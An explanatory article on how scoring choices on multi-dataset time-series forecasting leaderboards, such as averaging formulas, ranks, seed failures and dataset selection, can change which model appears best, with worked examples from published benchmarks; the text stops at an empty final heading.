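# Why average scores on multi-dataset forecasting leaderboards can mislead

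## What does a forecasting leaderboard measure?

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity use or a shop's quarterly sales. Forecasting means predicting the next values from the known ones. Forecasting models range from short statistical formulas to neural networks, and since about 2023 they have included time-series foundation models, large networks pretrained on many thousands of series. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of datasets with rules for testing on them. A leaderboard ranks the models by a score that averages each model's results over every dataset in the benchmark.

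That score sits at the end of a long calculation, and whoever runs the benchmark makes a decision at nearly every step of it.

### From raw series to one number

*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the procedure that most deep-learning papers follow. One of its datasets, ETTh1, can serve as an example. It contains 17,420 hourly readings in seven channels (parallel series) that record an electricity transformer's load and oil temperature.

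The evaluator splits the record by date. The model's parameters are fitted on the first 12 months (the training set), the next 4 months (the validation set) are used to decide when to stop training, and the score is computed on the 4 months after that (the test set). The evaluator doesn't shuffle the readings, because a model could then train on March and be scored on its forecast of February.

The evaluator then scales each channel by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. A value of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the training average, whatever the original unit. The errors are also in these units.

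Then the evaluator slides a window along the series. At each position the model receives the most recent steps, called the look-back window (or context length), and predicts the steps that follow. The number of steps to predict is the horizon. On ETTh1 the horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 hours, or 4 to 30 days. The window moves one hour at a time. With 30-day months, the four test months contain 2,880 hours, so a 96-hour horizon fits at 2,785 positions. Neighbouring positions share all but one of their target hours, so the 2,785 forecasts are far from independent.

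With seven channels and 96 hours at each position, the model makes about 1.9 million individual errors. Two formulas turn them into one number:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (forecast − actual)².
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |forecast − actual|.

An error of 4 counts twice as much as an error of 2 under MAE and four times as much under MSE, so a few large errors have a large effect on MSE.

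The evaluator repeats this for the other three horizons and averages the four results. For PatchTST, a widely used Transformer neural network, Ait Yahia and colleagues reprint a four-horizon MSE of 0.420 on ETTh1, which means a typical error of about 0.65 training standard deviations. On six other datasets, the same model's MSE ranges from 0.169 to 0.394. The mean across all seven is 0.308, the kind of figure a leaderboard reader sees.

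### Measuring against a simple forecast

It is hard to tell from an MSE of 0.420 alone whether a forecast was good. PatchTST's lower MSE of 0.169 on Electricity may only mean that electricity use is easier to predict than transformer temperature. A common solution is to compare the model with the seasonal naive forecast, which has no parameters to fit and repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. With a weekly cycle, for example, it uses last Monday's value at nine as the forecast for next Monday at nine.

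*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) uses this idea in the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error of a naive forecast on the past data. For seasonal series, the denominator uses the seasonal naive forecast.

For example, a shop's sales history might be 20, 30, 50 and 40 units in the four quarters of one year, and 22, 34, 52 and 44 in the next. The seasonal naive forecast for the second year is the first year's figures. It misses by 2, 4, 2 and 4 units, so the denominator is the average miss, 3.

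In the third year the shop sells 26, 39, 57 and 48 units. A model had forecast 24, 37, 55 and 48. Its absolute errors are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so its MAE is 1.5 and its MASE is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

The seasonal naive forecast for the third year repeats the second (22, 34, 52, 44) and misses by 4, 5, 5 and 4. Its MAE is 4.5 and its MASE is 1.5. The MASE is above 1 because sales grew faster in the third year than in the second, and the denominator uses only the history. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that a scaled error below 1 means a forecast is better than the average naive forecast on the training data. Such a forecast may not beat the seasonal naive forecast in the test period.

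When a dataset has many series, each one gets its own denominator, so a shop that sells thousands of units does not outweigh one that sells dozens. If a series barely changes from cycle to cycle, its denominator is close to zero and its MASE can become very large.

### Benchmarks that train on each dataset

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the two broad ways to run such a test dataset-centric and task-centric. In a dataset-centric test, researchers train a model on a dataset and test it on a later part of the same dataset. In a task-centric test, they apply one pretrained model to many forecasting tasks without further training, an approach known as zero-shot forecasting.

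The main example of the first kind is the long-horizon suite, the small set of datasets behind most deep-learning papers on forecasting. Ait Yahia and colleagues list eight of them:

| Dataset | Contents | Channels | Interval | Length (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | transformer temperature and load | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | transformer temperature and load | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
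| Electricity | consumption of 321 clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | road occupancy at 862 sensors | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | meteorological variables | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Exchange | exchange rates | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |

A ninth dataset, Illness, has shorter horizons of 24 to 60 steps. A task is one forecasting problem with a fixed dataset, horizon, test period and error measure, so nine datasets at four horizons each make 36 tasks.

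Many researchers run the suite through the Time Series Library (TSLib), open-source code from a group at Tsinghua University. In *Deep Time Series Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the library and use it to compare 13 models, which they rank on long-horizon forecasting by average MSE. They train each model from scratch on each dataset, so the PatchTST that forecasts Traffic has the same basic design as the one that forecasts ETTh1 but different weights. A score on this suite therefore reflects both a model's design and how it was trained, and anyone who wants to use the top-ranked model on new data has to train it again.

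The maintainers of *Time Series Library (TSLib)* have kept two long-horizon rankings since March 2024 because, according to the library's notes, papers had used inconsistent look-back lengths. In one ranking, every model receives 96 past steps. For the other, Wang and colleagues tried 96, 192, 336 and 512 steps and different model sizes to find each model's best performance. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) estimates that accuracy on the suite's ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange datasets is already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve.

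### Benchmarks for pretrained models

*GIFT-Eval*, from Salesforce's AI research group, is much larger, with about 144,000 series, roughly 100,000 of them from economics and finance (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024). It covers seven domains (economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations), with readings at intervals from ten seconds to a year.

Sources disagree on how many datasets *GIFT-Eval* contains. Aksu and colleagues count 23, of which 15 are univariate (one variable per series) and 8 multivariate. Salesforce's announcement and the workshop version of *GIFT-Eval* both give 28. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) gives 55, probably because it counts the same data at two sampling frequencies as two datasets, as Qiao and colleagues also do. Aksu and colleagues' paper also gives two figures for the number of observations, 177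 million in the text and about 158 million in the tables.

The benchmark contains 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, and each one counts as a separate task for scoring. Hourly electricity data, for example, is one task with a short horizon and another with a long one. For datasets without an established horizon, Aksu and colleagues set a short one and in many cases added a medium and a long one, 10 and 15 times as long as the short one. Horizons range from 6 to 900 steps.

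Aksu and colleagues test models on the last 10% of each dataset. Their test windows do not overlap, unlike those of the long-horizon suite, so the four test months of ETTh1 would yield 30 windows of 96 hours instead of 2,785. For each task they divide the model's error by the seasonal naive forecast's error on the same test data. In the shop example this would be 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. Their headline number is the model's average rank over the 97 tasks, based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of outcomes with probabilities. In August 2025 Salesforce added a second ranking by MASE.

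Most of the interest in GIFT-Eval is in pretrained models, but its leaderboard also includes other kinds. Statistical methods work directly from each series' history, and Aksu and colleagues trained and tuned eight neural networks separately on each dataset. In its *GIFT-Eval* instructions, Salesforce asks every team to label its entry as statistical, deep-learning, pretrained, fine-tuned, zero-shot or agentic (a multi-step system, often with a language model, that produces or selects forecasts). For the zero-shot label, the developers must not have trained the model on any part of the benchmark's datasets, including the parts set aside for training. A model labelled "pretrained" may have been trained on those parts. Models in neighbouring rows can therefore differ in how much of the benchmark's data they were trained on, as well as in how good they are.

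fev-bench, mostly the work of researchers at Amazon, has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, again in seven domains. Energy supplies 26 of the datasets, and retail and cloud computing 20 each. Shchur and colleagues made two choices that set it apart. They avoided repeating a dataset at several horizons and picked one that fits the use, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand or 30 for daily retail sales. They also included 46 tasks with covariates, which are extra inputs such as prices, promotions or a shop's location. The long-horizon suite and GIFT-Eval have no such tasks.

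fev-bench uses rolling-origin evaluation. The evaluator picks one or more cut-off dates, gives the model only the data from before each one, and averages the errors. Datasets with fewer than ten series get up to 20 cut-offs, and those with more than 2,000 series get one. Shchur and colleagues measure point forecasts with MASE and probabilistic forecasts with the scaled quantile loss, which has the same denominator. They ran nine pretrained models zero-shot, alongside statistical methods and models they trained for each task.

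### Why one number, and what goes into it

Qiao and colleagues recount that early deep-learning papers on forecasting each used four to six datasets, and that the selection changed from paper to paper. Readers therefore could not tell whether one paper's model was better than another's. A leaderboard solves this by comparing models on the same datasets. It also gives someone with a new series a first model to try and lets researchers track progress in the field. The blog post *Analysing the trend over time of GiftEval time series benchmark* (2025) reports that MASE on GIFT-Eval has improved by an average of 0.07 a year. People use a leaderboard to answer the question, in Shchur and colleagues' words, "Is model A more accurate than model B overall?" A table with 97 columns does not answer it directly, but an average does once someone has decided what "overall" covers.

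The three benchmarks settle the main decisions differently:

| Decision | Long-horizon suite in TSLib | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 36 | 97 | 100 |
| Horizons | four per dataset, mostly 96 to 720 steps | up to three per dataset and frequency, 6 to 900 steps | usually one per dataset, to suit the use |
| Test windows | overlapping, one step apart | non-overlapping | 1 to 20 cut-off dates |
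| Error measure | MSE and MAE on standardised data | CRPS, MAPE (percentage error) and MASE | scaled quantile loss and MASE |
| Summary | mean over datasets | average rank | average win rate and skill score |
| Training on the dataset | always | depends on the type of model | depends on the type of model |
| Covariates | none | none | in 46 tasks |

The two summaries in the fev-bench column are the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins and its average proportional reduction in error relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

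Leaderboard organisers also make decisions that are easier to miss. They choose which series to drop for poor quality, how to fill gaps in the rest, and how much history a model may use. They also limit how many hyperparameter settings (learning rate, model size and so on) a team may try before it records a final score. Hewamalage and colleagues add that errors can be summarised over all series together or separately for each step of the horizon, and that most error measures fail on some kinds of data. When a model crashes on a fev-bench task, Shchur and colleagues give it the seasonal naive forecast's score for that task, which determines how much the crash affects the model's results.

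## Can the averaging formula alone change the winner?

Two evaluators can start from the same errors for every model on every dataset and still name different winners if one averages the errors and the other averages the ranks. *Position* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025), a preprint arguing that long-horizon forecasting has no champion, includes results detailed enough for readers to try this.

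The comparison covered five models on 14 datasets at the usual four horizons. DLinear is a simple linear model. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer are Transformers, and TimeMixer combines versions of the series at several time scales. Seven datasets come from the long-horizon suite (the four ETT datasets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange). The other seven are much longer, with 400,000 to 3.8 million steps, and cover health recordings, air quality, rainfall and pedestrian counts.

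For each model and dataset, Brigato and colleagues searched over look-back windows, learning rates, numbers of layers and layer widths. Every model had the same search ranges except TimeMixer, whose larger versions needed too much GPU memory. They then trained each best setting three times with different random seeds, which change the network's starting weights. In total, they trained more than 3,500 networks. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), expands the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks. The numbers below are from the preprint.

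This is the MSE of four of the models, averaged over the three seeds and four horizons. TimeMixer needs separate treatment, for reasons given below.

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.425 |
| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.412 |
| ETTh2 | 0.485 | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.377 |
| ETTm2 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.166 | 0.168 |
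| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| Weather | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.224 |
| Exchange | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| MotorImagery | 4.592 | 3.775 | 1.692 | 3.649 |
| TDBrain | 1.151 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.970 |
| BeijingAir | 0.583 | 0.864 | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| BenzeneConcentration | 0.0082 | 0.0111 | 0.0117 | 0.0915 |
| AustraliaRainfall | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| KDDCup2018 | 0.997 | 1.086 | 1.088 | 1.045 |
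| PedestrianCounts | 0.298 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.311 |

### The arithmetic mean

The column means are 0.570 for iTransformer, 0.712 for TimeXer, 0.738 for PatchTST and 0.797 for DLinear. On a leaderboard, iTransformer would appear to win decisively, with an error 20% below the runner-up's.

Nearly all of iTransformer's lead over TimeXer comes from MotorImagery, where its MSE is 1.96 lower. Averaged over 14 datasets, that difference accounts for 0.140 of the 0.142 gap between the two models' averages. Without MotorImagery, the averages are 0.483 for iTransformer, 0.486 for TimeXer, and 0.505 for both PatchTST and DLinear.

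Errors on MotorImagery are much larger than on the other datasets. An MSE of 4.6 on standardised data means a typical error of about 2.1 training standard deviations, and MotorImagery accounts for 41% of the sum behind DLinear's average. Errors on BenzeneConcentration are so small that, although iTransformer's is 43% higher than DLinear's, the difference adds only 0.00025 to iTransformer's average.

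iTransformer's advantage on MotorImagery is real, and someone who wants to forecast that kind of data should care about it. At the 96-step horizon its MSE is 0.47, against 1.27 for TimeXer and 2.73 for DLinear. But the average of 0.570 gives a reader no way to tell a model that is much better on one dataset from a model that is somewhat better on all of them.

### Ratios to a baseline and the geometric mean

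An evaluator can keep datasets with large errors from dominating the average by dividing each error by a baseline model's error on the same dataset. Every dataset then contributes a ratio near 1. The arithmetic mean is a poor way to average these ratios.

The textbook passage *Choosing the Right Mean* compares two computers, A and B, on two programs. One program runs ten times faster on A and the other ten times faster on B. With A as the reference, B's relative running times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so A seems about five times as fast. With B as the reference, A's relative times are also 10 and 0.1, so B seems about five times as fast.

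The same thing happens with DLinear and PatchTST in the table above, where each model is ahead when it is the baseline. PatchTST's 14 ratios have an arithmetic mean of 1.011 with DLinear as the baseline, and DLinear's have a mean of 1.019 with PatchTST as the baseline.

*How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986), an article on summarising computer benchmarks, recommends using the geometric mean instead, which is the N-th root of the product of the N ratios. This equals the geometric mean of the model's errors divided by the geometric mean of the baseline's errors. Changing the baseline therefore rescales every model's score by the same constant and cannot change their order. PatchTST's geometric mean ratio to DLinear is 0.995 and DLinear's ratio to PatchTST is 1.005, so PatchTST is half a percent better with either baseline.

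The skill score on fev-bench uses this mean. Shchur and colleagues define it as

skill score = 1 − exp( average over tasks of log( model's error / baseline's error ) )

with the seasonal naive forecast as the baseline. The average of the logs, turned back with the exponential, is the geometric mean. A negative score means higher errors than the baseline's. They also limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one absurd result has a bounded effect. The guarantee about the baseline holds only while no ratio reaches those limits.

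With DLinear as the baseline, the geometric means are 0.926 for iTransformer, 0.995 for PatchTST, 1.000 for DLinear and 1.132 for TimeXer. iTransformer is still first, again because of MotorImagery. On the other 13 datasets its geometric mean is 0.994, nearly the same as DLinear's 1.000. TimeXer drops from second place to last.

The reason is BenzeneConcentration, where TimeXer's MSE is 0.0915, 11 times DLinear's. This error barely affects the arithmetic mean over the 14 datasets, adding less than 0.007. But a ratio of 11 has the same effect on the geometric mean whichever dataset it comes from, and this one raises TimeXer's score from 0.949 on the other 13 datasets to 1.132 on all 14.

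The geometric mean can mislead too, because when errors are close to zero, a difference too small for any user to notice can be a large ratio. It also doesn't track total losses. A shop's losses depend on how many units it misjudged, but a geometric mean of error ratios across shops can improve while the total number of misjudged units rises.

### Runs that fail

TimeXer's 0.0915 is itself an average over three seeds and four horizons. At the three longer horizons, its MSE was between 0.010 and 0.016, in line with the other Transformers. At 96 steps, the best seed had an MSE of 0.012, but the three seeds averaged 0.329, so at least one must have had an MSE of almost 0.5 or higher.

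PatchTST had similar trouble on BeijingAir, where at 96 steps its average was 1.667 and its best seed scored 0.518. Brigato and colleagues singled out these two cases as variable when they repeated part of their hyperparameter search to check its stability. Using the best seed's score for just these two entries changes the geometric mean to 0.967 for PatchTST and 0.978 for TimeXer, which puts both ahead of DLinear. The order of the models below iTransformer depends on a handful of the 672 training runs used for the table.

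TimeMixer's case is more extreme. On Exchange at 336 steps, its best seed had an MSE of 1.58, but its average over three seeds was 134,815. At least one run had diverged, meaning that training or forecasting became numerically unstable. This raised TimeMixer's average MSE to 33,705 over the four Exchange horizons and to 2,408 over all 14 datasets, where the other models averaged 0.57 to 0.80. One failure among TimeMixer's 168 final runs would be enough to produce that overall average.

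Different formulas deal with it very differently:

| How the evaluator summarises TimeMixer | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean of MSE | 2,408 |
| Arithmetic mean of MSE, best seed only | 0.763 |
| Geometric mean of ratios to DLinear | about 2.1 |
| The same, with ratios limited to 100 as on fev-bench | about 1.33 |
| The same, without Exchange | about 0.96 |
| Average rank among the five models | 3.00 |

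A very large error on one dataset barely changes a model's average rank, because the model can do no worse than last place there. By average rank, TimeMixer is in the middle of the table.

Whether a leaderboard should discount a failure like this depends mostly on how the model will be used. The failure matters little to someone who trains several networks and discards the broken ones, but someone who retrains automatically every night would want to know that one of three runs may fail this way. Reporting only the best seed hides that risk. It also makes the model look better than it is, because the evaluator picks the seed after seeing the test errors. Capping the ratios is a compromise whose effect depends on the number of tasks. A single ratio of 100 raises the geometric mean by 39% on a benchmark with 14 tasks and by less than 5% on one with 100.

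### Average rank and win rate

GIFT-Eval's headline number is the average rank. On each task, the evaluator ranks the models by error, with rank 1 for the lowest. Tied models each get the average of the places they occupy. A model's score is the mean of its ranks over all tasks.

fev-bench's average win rate, in which a tie counts as half a win, looks different but contains the same information. With M models,

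win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

so they always put the models in the same order. Shchur and colleagues prove that this also holds for Elo scores, the rating system from chess that many language-model leaderboards use, as long as every model has run on every task.

The 20% lead from the arithmetic mean disappears under average rank and win rate. In the table of four models, iTransformer and PatchTST tie for first with an average rank of 2.43, followed by TimeXer at 2.50 and DLinear at 2.64. Four equally good models would each have an average rank near 2.5. iTransformer wins 22 of 42 comparisons, or 52%.

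Ranks avoid the problem of outliers by ignoring the size of every difference. iTransformer gets a first place on MotorImagery for an MSE less than half of any other model's, and another on BeijingAir for beating TimeXer by 0.002. Win rates also ignore size. On fev-bench, AutoETS, an automatic version of the statistical method exponential smoothing, wins 33.0% of its comparisons on the scaled quantile loss, compared with 19.6% for the seasonal naive forecast. Its skill score, however, is −26.8%. It beats the seasonal naive forecast often enough, but its errors are presumably very large when it does badly. A reader who saw only win rates would think it was slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast.

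A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the table, so adding a model can reverse the order of two others by average rank even though their errors have not changed.

Brigato and colleagues provide an example with their own model, iPatch, which combines ideas from two existing models. iTransformer treats each variable's whole history as one unit and models relations between variables. PatchTST cuts each history into segments and models relations over time. iPatch cuts the history into cycles (usually one day) and applies attention, the Transformer's mechanism for relating parts of its input, first across variables and then across cycles. The team built iPatch to imitate the typical new-model paper, in which researchers modify an existing design and report a gain.

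The table gives average ranks over the 14 datasets for the five original models, computed in four ways, and then the ranks after iPatch is added. Lower ranks are better.

| Model | MSE, mean of seeds | MSE, best seed | MAE, mean of seeds | MAE, best seed | MSE, mean of seeds, with iPatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.07 | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| PatchTST | 2.93 | 2.71 | 3.14 | 3.07 | 3.50 |
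| iTransformer | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.86 | 3.07 | 3.71 |
| TimeMixer | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.64 | 3.57 |
| TimeXer | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 3.43 |
| iPatch | | | | | 3.07 |

iTransformer shares first place with PatchTST and TimeXer in the second column, but shares last place with DLinear in the last column. A model moves down one place on each dataset where iPatch beats it. iTransformer drops the most places in total because iPatch beats it on 11 datasets, compared with 8 each for PatchTST and TimeMixer and 7 each for DLinear and TimeXer.

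This matters for a live leaderboard, where the set of models keeps changing. If a team enters a close relative of an existing model that is slightly better on most tasks, the older model can fall behind rivals it had tied or beaten the week before. The skill score doesn't have this problem because its baseline stays fixed.

The winner by average rank also changes across the other columns. PatchTST wins on MSE with the best seed, iTransformer on MAE with the mean of seeds, and TimeMixer, which has an average MSE of 2,408, on MAE with the best seed.

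fev-bench also has a disagreement near the top. On MASE, TiRex (from the Austrian company NXAI) has a win rate of 77.0% and a skill score of 30.0%, while Google's TimesFM-2.5 has 76.1% and 30.2%. TiRex is second on one score and TimesFM-2.5 is second on the other. First place is not in dispute. Chronos-2, which like fev-bench itself comes from Amazon, leads on both scores and on both error measures, with 87.2% and 35.5% on MASE. When one model is better by a wide margin on most tasks, the formula makes no difference to who wins.

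### Could the gaps be chance?

With margins as small as 2.93 against 3.00, a different set of 14 datasets might have ranked the models differently. Brigato and colleagues recommend two tests for this, both using only the order of the models on each dataset.

The Friedman test compares all the models at once. If they were equally good, each would have an average rank close to the middle, which is 3.5 for six models. The test statistic measures how far the average ranks are from that. With N datasets and k models it is

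12N / (k(k + 1)) × ( sum of squared average ranks − k(k + 1)² / 4 )

For the six models with iPatch, N is 14 and k is 6. The squared average ranks add up to 73.79, the term to subtract is 73.5, and the factor in front is 4, so the statistic is 1.14. It would be 0 if all average ranks were equal and 70 if the models finished in the same order on every dataset. To be significant at the usual 5% level, it would have to exceed about 11.1.

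The p-value is 0.95, meaning that if the six models were equally good, chance alone would spread their ranks at least this far apart 95% of the time. iPatch has the best average rank and the second-best average MSE and MAE. Brigato and colleagues note that this would usually be enough for a paper to present it as the leading model, but the test provides no evidence that iPatch is better than the others, or that any of the others is better than DLinear.

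The sign test counts how many datasets each of two models wins and calculates how likely such a split would be if both were equally likely to win each dataset. Most of the 15 pairs among the six models split 7–7 or 8–6. DLinear, the simplest of the six, wins on six or seven of the 14 datasets against every rival. Only iPatch against iTransformer stands out, at 11–3. Brigato and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for this pair and conclude that iPatch outperforms its predecessor, though it is not a clear overall winner.

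That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The exact two-sided p-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 0.057, so the result just misses the 5% level. With 15 pairs, one would also expect to see about 0.9 splits that lopsided if all six models were equally good. (In the study's defence, iPatch against iTransformer is the pair they would have picked in advance, since they designed one to improve on the other.)

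iPatch also has a higher average MSE than iTransformer, 0.604 against 0.570. Several of its 11 wins are tiny, such as 0.9773 against 0.9783 on TDBrain and 0.8489 against 0.8493 on AustraliaRainfall, while it loses by 26% on MotorImagery and 12% on Exchange. Even by the geometric mean of the ratios, iPatch's error is almost 1% higher. The sign test measures only how often each model wins, and here the model that wins more often has the higher error by both averages.

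A p-value of 0.95 does not prove that the models are equal. With only 14 datasets, a model needs to win on at least 12 to reach the 5% level. A model that is truly better on 70% of all datasets would do so only about 16% of the time. With 100 tasks, 61 wins are enough, and the same model would reach that number about 98% of the time.

Both tests also assume that the datasets are independent. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain readings from the same transformer at hourly and 15-minute intervals, so a win on both is hardly two separate pieces of evidence.

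### The bootstrap on fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues instead use a paired bootstrap over tasks, which gives a range for the size of the gap as well as a verdict. It works as follows.

1. Put the errors in a grid with one row for each task and one column for each model.
2. Draw 100 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
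3. Compute the win rate and skill score of one model against another on this new set of rows.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and discard the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. What remains is the 95% confidence interval.

If the entire interval is above 50% for a win rate, or above zero for a skill score, the first model would probably still be ahead on a different selection of similar tasks.

A bootstrap over Brigato and colleagues' 14 datasets would leave MotorImagery out of about 35% of the random draws. In those draws iTransformer's lead in average MSE would mostly vanish, so the interval for the lead would be wide. The single average of 0.570 does not show this uncertainty.

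The method is called "paired" because it draws whole rows. Some tasks are hard for every model, so the models' scores rise and fall together from one draw to the next. Separate intervals for two models could overlap a lot even if one model beat the other in nearly every draw, so fev-bench includes intervals only for pairs of models.

On the scaled quantile loss, the intervals separate Chronos-2 from every other model but do not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5. TiRex still has the higher win rate (83.3% against 79.6%) and skill score (42.6% against 42.2%). Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could be second with different tasks or weights.

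The bootstrap takes each model's error on each task as given, so it does not account for random variation between training runs, which is what ruined TimeMixer's average. It also treats the 100 tasks as independent draws from one large pool, although 15 of them come from a single collection of cloud-monitoring data and several others are the same source sampled at different frequencies, such as the daily, weekly and monthly versions of the retail dataset M5. Intervals that accounted for both problems would probably be somewhat wider than the published ones. The runner-up would still trail a model that wins 91% of its comparisons, but the order of closely matched models is even less certain than the published intervals suggest.

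## How much does the ranking depend on which datasets are included?

The fev-bench bootstrap draws tasks at random, but in practice people choose the datasets, and a researcher with a new model can choose them after seeing the results. *Cherry-picking in time series forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) measures how much someone could gain that way.

### Searching for a favourable subset

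The study compared 13 forecasting methods, including classical statistical ones and neural networks, using SMAPE (symmetric mean absolute percentage error). SMAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. If a shop sells 26 units and the forecast was 24, the error is 2 / 25, or 8%. Because SMAPE is a percentage, it can be compared across datasets with different units.

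The search works like this:

1. Compute every method's SMAPE on every dataset.
2. Fix a number of datasets, such as four, and list all the subsets of that size.
3. Rank the 13 methods on each subset.
4. Record the best position that each method reaches on any subset.

| Datasets in the subset | Methods that can come first | Methods that can reach the top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
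| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |

A smaller subset makes the trick easier, because it contains fewer datasets on which a method can do badly.

Choosing which datasets to include can easily change which model ranks first. In the forecasting errors that Brigato and colleagues published for five models on 14 datasets, each model ranks first on at least one of the 1,001 possible subsets of four datasets.

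| Model to promote | Four datasets to use | Its average MSE | Runner-up's average MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | AustraliaRainfall, BeijingAir, BenzeneConcentration, KDDCup2018 | 0.607 | 0.622 (TimeMixer) |
| PatchTST | ETTh1, ETTm1, PedestrianCounts, Weather | 0.331 | 0.341 (iTransformer) |
| iTransformer | BeijingAir, ETTh1, MotorImagery, PedestrianCounts | 0.748 | 1.242 (TimeXer) |
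| TimeMixer | BenzeneConcentration, ETTh2, KDDCup2018, PedestrianCounts | 0.427 | 0.442 (PatchTST) |
| TimeXer | ETTh2, Exchange, TDBrain, Weather | 0.567 | 0.574 (iTransformer) |

Each model also has the best average rank on its own four datasets, so switching from the mean to ranks would not reveal the selection. DLinear has the worst average rank of the five models across all 14 datasets. None of these lists would look odd in a paper. DLinear's list covers rainfall, air quality and a gas measurement, so someone could describe it as a benchmark for environmental forecasting.

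These are worst cases. A method counts towards the 46% if it ranks first on even one subset, though it may do poorly on most others. The experiment shows what a determined author could do, but it isn't evidence that authors choose datasets this way. The effect can also arise unintentionally. If many teams each test on a different handful of datasets, some of their models will come first by luck, and teams are probably keenest to publish those results.

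*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) named this problem, using examples from other areas of machine learning. One is SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, with scores for 55 models. Different selections of the eight tasks produced very different top fives. However, three of the designs (lightweight convolutions, dynamic convolutions and transparent attention) never made the top five in any selection the paper lists. Similarly, in the forecasting experiment, 3 of the 13 methods can't reach the top three with any four datasets. Even a small benchmark can therefore rule out weak models, but it is much less reliable for identifying the best of the good ones.

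### Merging datasets and dropping horizons

Some seemingly minor reporting choices can also change the winner. iTransformer reported results for each of the four ETT datasets in the long-horizon suite and also averaged the four into one, on the grounds that they are so similar. According to Brigato and colleagues, this raised iTransformer's reported share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4% on MSE and from 47.2% to 85.7% on MAE. The lower percentages match 12 and 17 wins out of 36 tasks, and the higher ones match 5/7 and 6/7. Part of the rise may come from averaging over horizons, which a note to the table also mentions.

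Merging the ETT datasets helped iTransformer because it was relatively weak on them and they made up four of the nine datasets. The paper that introduced TimeXer counted the four separately and reported wins on six of seven datasets. Both conventions are defensible, but the difference let two teams each report a dominant model on largely the same data.

Merging the ETT datasets also changes the order in the 14-dataset comparison. Among the four models other than TimeMixer, PatchTST and iTransformer tied for first by average rank, at 2.43. Averaging the errors on the four ETT datasets and counting them as one dataset puts iTransformer and TimeXer in a tie for first at 2.36 and drops PatchTST to third at 2.55. PatchTST has the lowest error on two of the four ETT datasets and loses most of that advantage when the four count as one.

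Horizons offer a similar choice. Brigato and colleagues took six datasets (the four ETT ones, Weather and Exchange) and removed one of the four horizons at a time. This left 18 tasks, which would pass as a reasonable evaluation in most papers. These are the average MSEs:

| Horizons included | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.422 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.386 | TimeXer, by less than 0.001 |
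| Without 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 | TimeXer |
| Without 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 | TimeXer |
| Without 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 | DLinear |
| Without 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 | iTransformer |

The changes at the top between TimeXer and iTransformer are not very informative, because PatchTST, TimeXer and iTransformer are within 0.005 of each other in three of the four reduced versions. DLinear, however, moves from clearly last with all four horizons to first by 0.022 without the 336-step horizon. Calculated from the averages, DLinear's MSE is about 0.68 at 336 steps, compared with 0.43 to 0.47 for the other models. At 720 steps DLinear is the best of the four, with 0.47 against 0.57 to 0.59. Exchange has by far the largest errors of the six datasets, so it probably causes most of this reversal.

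Some benchmarks rely on a single horizon. Brigato and colleagues point out that BasicTS+, a comparison of 28 models, tests long-horizon forecasting only at 336 steps. On the six datasets above, using only that horizon would put iTransformer first and DLinear last. TFB, another large comparison, reports results at all four horizons but uses only the 96-step results to analyse which models suit which kinds of data.

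### How many datasets are enough?

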